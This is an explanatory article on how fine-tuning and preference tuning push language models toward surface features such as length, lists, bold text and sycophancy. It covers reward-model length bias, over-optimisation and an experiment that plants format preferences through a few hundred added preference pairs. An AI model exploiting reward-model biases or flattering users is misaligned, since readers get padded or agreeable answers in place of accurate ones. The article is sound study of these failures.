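# Whether fine-tuning makes language models overfit to surface features of their training data

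## Fine-tuning, surface features and what overfitting means here

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a small, selected set of texts after pretraining, its long first training on general text. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In machine learning, a model overfits when it picks up regularities in its training data that do not hold outside that data. Researchers who study overfitting in fine-tuning ask whether models pick up the surface features of their training answers instead of what the developers chose those answers to teach. A surface feature is any property of a text that one can measure without judging whether the content is right, such as its length, its bullet points or how often it uses a certain word.

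### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any fine-tuning on instructions or preferences. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, and fine-tuning visibly changed only the form of the answer. This is why it is hard to separate what fine-tuning is meant to teach from the surface features of its training data.

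The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable; when the prompts are instructions, the step also goes by the name of instruction tuning. For an instruction I and an answer made of tokens C₁ to Cₙ, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, as

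loss = − Σⱼ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁)

Each token of the answer adds a penalty to the loss, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model made that token. The tokens of the instruction serve as context and normally add no penalty. The loss does not separate content from style, so a date and a bullet point add the same penalty if the model gave them the same probability. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 30% of the example answers to one kind of question open with "Certainly", the best-fitting model gives that opening a probability of 30%.

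Preference tuning comes next and uses comparisons between answers. The standard recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. The scores have a meaning through the Bradley-Terry formula:

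P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores mean an even chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. Training lowers the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which raises the score of the labellers' choice relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

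average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the reference is usually the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

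The same paper introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best policy for the RLHF objective has a known form,

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solved for r, the equation gives a reward in terms of the policy itself: β × log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one compares two answers to it. Rafailov and colleagues put this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trained the policy directly on the pairs. No separate reward model is necessary, but the policy still learns from the same differences between preferred and rejected answers.

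### Why a dominant feature gets learned

A surface feature is dominant if it is frequent in the example answers, or more frequent in preferred answers than in rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the example answers, so the model learns the first kind directly. A reward model can learn the second kind from the labellers' preferences. For example, if labellers preferred the longer answer in 70% of the pairs, for whatever reason, a reward model can agree with them 70% of the time by choosing the answer with more words, without using any information about the content.

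That is a respectable score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that every labeller has the same probability of siding with the majority view on every pair, that probability is about 84%. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would then match a labeller's choice about 84% of the time, which is 34 percentage points above chance. The word counter is 20 points above chance.

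The formula also determines the size of the bonus for length. If the reward model adds a constant w to the score of the longer answer and uses no other feature, the loss is lowest where sigmoid(w) = 0.7, so w = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611. During training, each pair affects the scores with a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. At this value of w, the 70% of pairs in which the longer answer won raise the bonus with a weight of 0.3, and the other 30% lower it with a weight of 0.7. These effects balance, so any further improvement has to come from features other than length. A real reward model can therefore learn much besides the dominant feature. But where longer answers won because they contained more correct information, the loss does not distinguish a model that rewards the information from one that rewards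 length. A link of this kind, which holds in the training data but not in general, is a spurious correlation.

The policy can then turn a modest preference for long answers into near-constant use of them. Suppose a starting model writes a long and a short answer equally often, with equally good content. With the bonus of 0.85, the formula for the best policy has the tuned model writing the long answer 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, 98.6% when β is 0.2, and 99.98% when β is 0.1. Actual training runs may stop well short of this optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that in the limit of no penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

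DPO has the same optimum but an extra weakness. A typical data set contains only one judgment per pair of answers, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. Raheja and Pochhi describe DPO as prone to overfit when preferences are this one-sided. They add that DPO's tie to the reference model holds only at the optimal solution, whereas RLHF applies its penalty throughout training.

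### Three meanings of overfitting

People who complain that a chatbot has "overfitted" to some mannerism may mean quite different things by it.

People who say a model has overfit to a mannerism may mean only that it reproduces the mannerism about as often as its training answers contain it, which is what supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is for. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 400 of their training answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, excluding any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. A model that writes long, impersonal answers after such training has learned what the researchers selected.

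They may mean amplification, where the model produces the feature more often than it appears in the training data, as in the move from 70% to 98.6% in the example above. Specialists usually discuss this as over-optimisation, which Lambert separates from overfitting. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at what the reward model measures, but that measure matches less and less what users want. The distinction holds for the policy but is less clear for the reward model, since a reward model that scores padding highly has itself applied a pattern from its training pairs to answers where the pattern fails.

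Strictly, overfitting to a surface feature means relying on it where it no longer helps. For example, a model that learned to use bullet points from questions that called for a list might also use them in a letter of condolence. The measure for this is the generalisation gap, the difference in performance between inputs that resemble the training data (in-distribution) and inputs that differ from them in a known way (out-of-distribution). In a small check by Zhou and colleagues, 44 of 50 answers by their model (88%) met the requirements of the prompt, as did 16 of 20 answers (80%) to prompts whose format had no counterpart in the training set. On 20 prompts, that gap amounts to fewer than two answers, and some of the 20 also belonged to the 50. Zhou and colleagues took the result as a sign of good generalisation and noted that the sample was small.

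In the textbook symptom of overfitting, loss keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on held-out data. None of these three is quite that symptom, and fine-tuned models often show it without giving worse answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the held-out loss of OpenAI's SFT models had begun to show overfitting after one pass over the data. OpenAI still trained them for 16 passes, and the further passes raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that perplexity, a measure based on this loss, did not track answer quality, and they chose among saved versions of their model by hand.

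In other settings the symptom does matter. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary instruction tuning with a variant that also includes the loss on the instruction. Ordinary tuning led to lower loss on the training data but higher loss on new data, and its outputs shared more wording with the training examples. On one data set of long instructions with short answers, the variant raised the share of comparisons won against an older OpenAI model from 4.4% to 9.8%. On the data of Zhou and colleagues it made almost no difference (33.1% against 32.9%). So instruction tuning can overfit to the wording of its examples, to a degree that depends on the data, but loss alone doesn't show which features the model has picked up.

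### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning mostly teaches surface features, and that this is not a problem. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the tuning that follows, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. In other words, the model learns which of the many forms of text it already knows are suitable for its answers. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, whose prompts varied but whose answers shared a uniform style. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in 43% of comparisons.

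The hypothesis has not held up in that form. Lambert objects that although a few thousand examples can change a model's manner and improve its scores on chat tests, the gains often do not carry over to harder skills. He also points out that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of format.

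Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, traced part of the dispute over the hypothesis to undefined words such as "knowledge" and offered a measurable version of it. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights to reach a chosen level of performance. The hypothesis then becomes that pretraining makes this program short for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. For some of the tasks they tried, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. They also found that getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and that post-training (all the training after pretraining) cut this length by several orders of magnitude. These lengths measure only the amount of information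 needed, and a short program may unlock a skill as well as set a format.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped internal states between base and post-trained versions of the same models. From the middle of the network onward, the states that represent a text were interchangeable, which partly supports the hypothesis. But post-training had also changed weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements, so the change went deeper than output format.

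Even the weaker versions of the hypothesis complicate the study of overfitting. If format is a large part of what fine-tuning is meant to teach, a tuned model's use of the format of its training answers is no evidence of a fault. Format can also affect performance. Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question, and preliminary experiments suggested that this consistent format generally improved performance. They guessed that it helped the model work through a problem in steps. Removing the acknowledgement as a mannerism might therefore have made the answers worse.

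### Four tests and the rival explanations

To show that fine-tuning has made a model overfit to a surface feature, one needs evidence on four points:

1. The feature dominates the data. It is frequent in the example answers, or more frequent in preferred answers than in rejected ones.
2. The tuned model shows the feature more than its own base model does.
3. Editing the data changes the feature. If researchers remove or reverse it in the training set, leave the rest alone and train again, the model's output should change accordingly.
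4. The feature persists, or does harm, where it does not help.

The first two can show only that the model and the data share a feature and that the feature grew during tuning. The third provides the evidence of cause. A feature can pass all three and still be something the model was right to learn, so whether it is overfitting in the strict sense depends on the fourth.

The same mannerism can also come from the pretraining data or the prompt. The formula for the best policy includes the reference model's probabilities as a multiplier, so a feature that appeared in nine out of ten of the base model's answers will probably still be common after tuning, whatever the tuning data contained. Comparing the tuned model with the base model guards against attributing such a feature to the tuning data. But a base model often needs a few worked examples before it will answer at all, and their length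 and layout may affect its answers. OpenAI's researchers held a competition to find the best such prefix for GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT. Products also have a system prompt, a text that the provider places before the user's words. In 2023, chat models were known for refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and Lambert attributes part of this fault to deployment settings of this kind.

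Decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, can amplify a feature without any training. Zhou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, this temperature raises the first to 77%. They also penalised tokens that had already occurred, which makes repeated words less likely. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless both use the same settings.

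Finally, readers may want the feature. Lambert says that average users of Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers side by side, often like longer and more complete answers, and that these can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. A preference label records which answer someone chose but not why. To find out whether the extra words helped, researchers need a second measure, such as the answer's accuracy or the judgment of a reader who has had time to check it.

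## Length: how long fine-tuned models' answers are, and why

After SFT, models tend to write long answers if their training answers were long. Preference tuning then usually lengthens the answers further, sometimes far beyond those in the preference data. Judging whether the extra tokens are useful is much harder than counting them.

### Supervised fine-tuning: copied length and copied wording

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B separately on several instruction data sets. Alpaca has 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, Dolly has 15,000 written by people, and LIMA, the data set behind the superficial alignment hypothesis, has about 1,000 long, careful answers. Models tuned on data sets with longer answers gave longer answers to a common set of test prompts. One would expect this from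 the SFT loss, and it isn't a fault in itself.

Long answers become a problem when the model doesn't know enough to fill them. After full fine-tuning on LIMA, Llama 2 7B sometimes began with correct facts and then invented others to keep going. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce the LIMA answers to their essentials and trained the model again on the short versions. The new model's answers were shorter and contained fewer invented facts. They scored lower for depth but higher for factuality and helpfulness. GPT-4 removed content as well as words, so the experiment did not change length alone. Still, it comes close to the third test (editing the data to see whether the feature changes), and it shows the kind of harm that the fourth test is meant to detect. When the model did know the subject, however, its long answers were accurate and human experts preferred them.

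The same researchers looked for wording copied from the training data. They called a token in a tuned model's answer "shifted" if it was not among the base model's top three predictions given the same preceding text. In the model they had fully fine-tuned on Alpaca, 81.2% of the words that began with a shifted token also occurred in the Alpaca data, and they suggested overfitting as a possible cause. That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alpaca's 52,000 examples contain most common English words anyway.

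Their work on whole phrases is more convincing. Human experts marked false or useless phrases in the answers of models tuned on LIMA and Dolly, then searched the training data for an example that could have supplied each one. They found a related example for 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but for only 13.9% of 500 phrases from models tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. People looking for a connection may find one too easily, but that would not explain such a large difference between the two methods. In one case, given a prompt about what causes the northern lights, the Dolly model listed good places to see them, an answer it had taken almost directly from its training set.

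Models may memorise short training answers. SFT normally computes its loss on the answer alone, so a data set of long instructions and brief answers gives the model few tokens to learn from. Shi and colleagues tested a variant that also includes the loss on the instruction, and it helped most on data of this kind and when there were few examples. The gain was larger on a data set whose instructions were 24.7 times as long as the answers than on one whose instructions were half as long as the answers. On another set with short answers, the variant about doubled the share of comparisons won. A language model judged those comparisons, however, and on 18 conventional tests the average score rose only from 48.2 to 48.7. Shi and colleagues hypothesise that models overfit to short outputs. They also tried a KL penalty as a remedy, but it made the model worse at following instructions.

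### How reward models come to favour length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, took apart the RLHF procedure to see how much of its success came from length. They started from Llama 7B models that had already been through SFT and used three preference data sets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of answers to general questions, judged by people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the preference.
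- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under a prompt that asked for unhelpful output, so the labels are synthetic.

For each data set, they trained a reward model and then trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. They sampled eight answers to the same prompt and computed the correlation between reward and length, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none.

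| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after RLHF into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within a bucket:

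gain at fixed length = Σ (n_b / N) × (mean reward after RLHF in b − mean reward after SFT in b)

Here b is a bucket, n_b is the number of answers in it from both models, and N is the total number of answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 in total but by only 0.02 at fixed length. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving to longer answers, which the reward model already scored higher.

On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after RLHF were similar enough in length to compare within buckets, which makes this estimate less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the reward gain that remained at fixed length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The Stack answers were also close to the maximum length allowed, so the policy had little room to gain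 reward by writing more.

Next, they threw away the reward model and rewarded length directly:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, and L was 156 for WebGPT. Language models simulating human annotators judged the answers. Against the SFT model, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT (ordinary RLHF won 58%), 59% on Stack (RLHF 58%), and 64% on RLCD (RLHF 63%).

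A preference for long answers doesn't seem to fully explain the judges' choices. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, these won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although they averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118. So training on length had changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the penalty may push it to lengthen answers with more description instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

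The reward follows length closely even though the longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. A reward model that used only length would give the longer answer a bonus of just 0.23 on such data, against 0.85 in the earlier example with a 70% majority. But a correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores goes along with length, not the size of the bonus, so even a small bonus can account for most of the variation if the model learns little else. That seems to have happened here. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. Where a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong.

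### Changing the preference data

If the data cause the bias, balancing them should remove it. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, and by the same amounts. The results differed a good deal between data sets. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than those of the SFT model it started from, and the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary RLHF answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

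The result of the third test is a clear yes on Stack but doubtful elsewhere. The Stack result matters most for the question of overfitting because it shows that a model's answers can become both better and shorter if the data contain other features it can learn. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a refusal or a short reply is often the safe choice. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and RLHF with this reward did not lengthen the answers. Whether a reward model favours length therefore depends on the preferences it learns from.

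Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, changed the reward model rather than the data. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a smaller one with 560 million, using Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, so that it could pick up coarse features such as length but little of the meaning. They combined the two models' scores to predict the labeller's choice, so the large model did not have to account for whatever the small one could explain by length. They then discarded the small model and used only the large one for RLHF.

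Ordinary RLHF lengthened the answers of an Alpaca-tuned model by 34%, while this method lengthened them by 14%. Human judges preferred the model with shorter answers, which won 57.5% of comparisons when ties counted as half a win. The method only partly removed the bias toward longer answers. For the reward model based on the Alpaca-tuned model, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15.

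That correlation was weak to begin with. The reward model based on another language model, BLOOMZ, had a correlation of 0.39, but RLHF with BLOOMZ lengthened answers by only 2%. A correlation on existing text is evidently a poor predictor of how a policy will behave once it is trained against the reward. The KL penalty also affects length. In a summarisation task, Shen and colleagues found that outputs averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries.

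### DPO: a small difference in the data, a large one in the answers

DPO also lengthens answers. When Singhal and colleagues ran it on their three data sets, the mean length rose from 59 to 68 tokens on RLCD, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 100 to 164 on WebGPT.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, asked where the extra length comes from. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts with human judgements. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both data sets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues (5% longer) and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries (8% longer). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones. Lower values of β, which let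 the model move further from the reference model, led to longer answers.

This is amplification on a scale that imitation can't explain. Park and colleagues looked for its source in the implicit reward, β × log(policy / reference), which one can compute for any answer. They fitted a straight line to it,

implicit reward = a + b × length + error

and calculated R², the share of the variation in reward that the line accounts for:

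R² = 1 − (variance of the error) / (variance of the reward)

R² is the share of the variation in reward that length accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On the preferred and rejected answers in the data, the implicit reward had little or no relation to length. On answers that the tuned policy wrote, length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation, a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68. Park and colleagues concluded that the length bias appears outside the training distribution. A developer who tested the implicit reward only on held-out pairs from the same data set would have found almost no length bias.

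Part of this apparent generalisation gap may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The policy tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does, so each token adds to the reward on average. A long answer from the policy would then have a higher implicit reward than a short one even if tuning had taught the model nothing about length. The relation with length also appeared in models that Park and colleagues had trained to avoid long answers, which supports this explanation. The doubling in length is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on how the reward is computed.

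Their remedy was to subtract a cost for length from the RLHF objective, α for every token. When one goes through the same derivation as for ordinary DPO, the cost ends up inside the loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(d + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

Here d is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Suppose α is 0.01, the value for one of their dialogue experiments, and d is 0 because training has just begun. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight of 0.5. With the length term, a pair has a weight of 0.45 if the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer and 0.55 if it is 20 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the preference and more from pairs where the preferred answer is shorter.

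Models trained with the length term wrote answers only a little longer than the SFT model's. At the same β, GPT-4 judged their win rates to be not significantly different from those of ordinary DPO. Among models with the same average answer length, the length term improved win rates by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries. Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass over the data) and reached its best win rate there. With the length term, the win rate kept rising for two epochs. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO improves quickly by lengthening answers but fails to learn subtler features. They tested one model size and two small data sets, so how far this holds for larger models was an open question in 2024.

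### Are longer answers simply better?

Comparisons by a language model can't settle this alone, because such judges are known to favour longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate length from quality by modifying AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with fixed reference answers. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, which average 363 words. The modified test, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of references, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compares each answer with a reference in the same length range.

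They applied both tests to Tülu 2, a family of open models available with and without DPO. DPO had lengthened the answers by 39% to 45%, depending on model size. On the original test, it raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 6.5 points for 13 billion and 8.3 points for 70 billion. On the length-matched test, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. So 68% to 84% of the improvement remained, far more than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found for reward on WebGPT. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is based on a judge's choices and the other on a reward model's scores. Matching by length also means that the versions with and without DPO may be compared against different reference answers. Even so, padding alone does not explain the gains from DPO.

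Hu and colleagues also asked people. They had GPT-4 write concise and detailed versions of its answers and compared them with its usual ones. People preferred the concise version in only 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed one in 61.6%. GPT-4 as a judge gave 16.0% and 65.8%, so in this case people objected to brevity even more than the model did. When the references had a similar length, the human figures were 29.6% and 56.0%. A good part of the preference for detail therefore went away, though not all of it. (The matching is rough for short answers: a reply of 50 words can still face a reference of 150.)

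People probably liked the longer answers for their information. An answer containing three copies of the same text lost to a single copy, as did answers full of loosely related detail, although GPT-4 was the only judge in these cases. People can also prefer a short answer when the question is simple. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a reply of more than 500 words, while the human judges chose the shorter one.

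Length-controlled AlpacaEval is an alternative to matching lengths. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices with length as one of the inputs, then removes the length term. Hu and colleagues criticise it because it gave concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, compared with 10.8% from human judges, though this is not quite the right comparison.

The correction is meant to estimate what the judge would choose if both answers had the same length, so it is fairer to compare its results with people's choices on the length-matched test. In that test, people chose the concise answers 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0% of the time, fairly close to the length-controlled figures of 35.2% and 54.1%. The correction was too large for a third set of answers, from a prompt that asked for relevance and logic as well as detail. The length-controlled figure for these was 49.4%, but people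 chose them 58.9% of the time.

### Fitting the bias in order to remove it

The experiments of 2023 and early 2024 used small models that are now several generations old. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on part of the HH data. The Qwen reward model agreed with the labeller on 80.7% of the test pairs where the labeller had chosen the longer answer, but on only 56.9% of those where the labeller had chosen the shorter one. For the Gemma reward model the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy was still 66.4%, because the labeller had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the pairs.

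Earlier corrections mostly assumed that each extra token adds the same amount of reward. Zhao and colleagues instead measured how reward varies with length by training a small network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. The reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct long answers too much or short ones too little.

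They then trained the reward model further to agree with the labellers while correlating as little as possible with the small network's prediction. They alternated between training the two models, eight steps each, so that the small network could follow the bias as it changed. Afterwards, the Qwen reward model was right in 73.6% of the pairs where the longer answer had won and 65.7% of those where the shorter had. For Gemma, the figures were 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall accuracy changed little, from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma.

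To see the effect on a policy, Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and ran DPO on the new labels. The average answer became about 30% shorter, falling from 254 to 174 tokens for Qwen and from 267 to 189 for Gemma. A fixed penalty per token had only reduced these averages to 227 and 250. Quality also improved modestly. The length-controlled win rate against the SFT model rose from 58.6% to 62.2% for Qwen and from 57.4% to 59.5% for Gemma. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the share of prompts handled correctly rose by 1.6 percentage points for both models.

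Zero correlation between reward and length may not be the right target. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often prefer detailed answers, and that some prompts ask for them, so a reward model that has no relation to length may ignore a real preference. Correcting for length also leaves every other surface feature uncorrected, so the fine-tuned model may learn to overuse lists or bold text instead.

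## Lists, bold text, emojis and jargon in reward models

Lists and bold text are easier to study than length because a researcher can remove them from an answer and leave its words almost unchanged. The two versions form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one feature. If a reward model scores them differently, that feature must be the reason. Researchers have used such pairs to trace formatting from preference data into reward models and then into the answers of tuned models.

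### Planting a preference for lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had several open chat models answer prompts from the comparison site Arena. They selected answers that contained a certain pattern, such as a list, and made a second version of each without it. They used 200 of these pairs to test each pattern. A reward model unaffected by the pattern would score each version higher about half the time.

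Most of the models tested strongly preferred some formats over others. FsfairX, an open reward model, chose the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. GPT-4, as a judge, chose bold text in 89.5% of pairs and emojis in 86.8%, counting ties as half a win.

To see how much data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues formed 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4. In each pair, one answer had a clearly higher score. They deleted every example that contained the pattern, then trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, starting from the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct. It chose the list in 51% of the test pairs. They then added new pairs, made like the test pairs, in which the version with the pattern was always marked as preferred.

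| Added pairs as a share of the data | Reward model chooses the list | Reward model chooses bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested |

A share of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, and for lists the first 100 or so produced most of the effect. The added pairs probably have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in the list, so nothing else can explain the label. The deletion had also removed any pairs in which the answer with a list was rejected.

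This result also occurs without planted examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback with the patterned examples left in, it chose bold text in 89% of the test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting all pairs with either pattern lowered these figures to 49% and 52.5%, so this clearly passes the third test (whether editing the data changes the feature).

Zhang and colleagues also argue that deletion does not fully remove the bias, because one of their filtered reward models still chose bold text in 57.5% of pairs. This evidence is thin, since with 200 pairs chance alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 30 tries, and their other filtered model showed no preference.

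The better argument against deletion is that it removed 57% of the training pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. An alternative method split the reward into one part for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality part and the number of list items or bold words. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with 72.8% accuracy on the same questions.

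### How the preference reaches the policy

A reward model can influence answers without any further training. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues did this with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model that had both planted preferences. As n grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

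For DPO, they sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts from the same chat model and paired the answers with the highest and lowest reward for training. After tuning, the models used more bold text and more lists, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither pattern. Perhaps formatting tends to come with other features that this reward model still scored higher, such as length.

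Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of formatting, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold text.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
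| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

In the three-round version, the tuned model writes new answers after each round and the reward model ranks them. The first round used 20,000 prompts and produced about as much formatting as the single round with 60,000. The later rounds added much more. Once the tuned model uses more lists, the reward model has more of them to rank highly, so the preference for lists can grow with each round.

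The reward model in these runs had planted preferences, but ordinary data can have a similar effect. A public model that another group tuned from the same starting point, with a similar method but no planted pairs, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The rising win rates suggest that the answers improved along with the formatting, but they are harder to interpret because the judge, GPT-4, itself favours bold text.

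### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Some surface features are harder to isolate because they are part of the wording. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They call an answer vague if it touches on many aspects of a topic but gives no detail on any.

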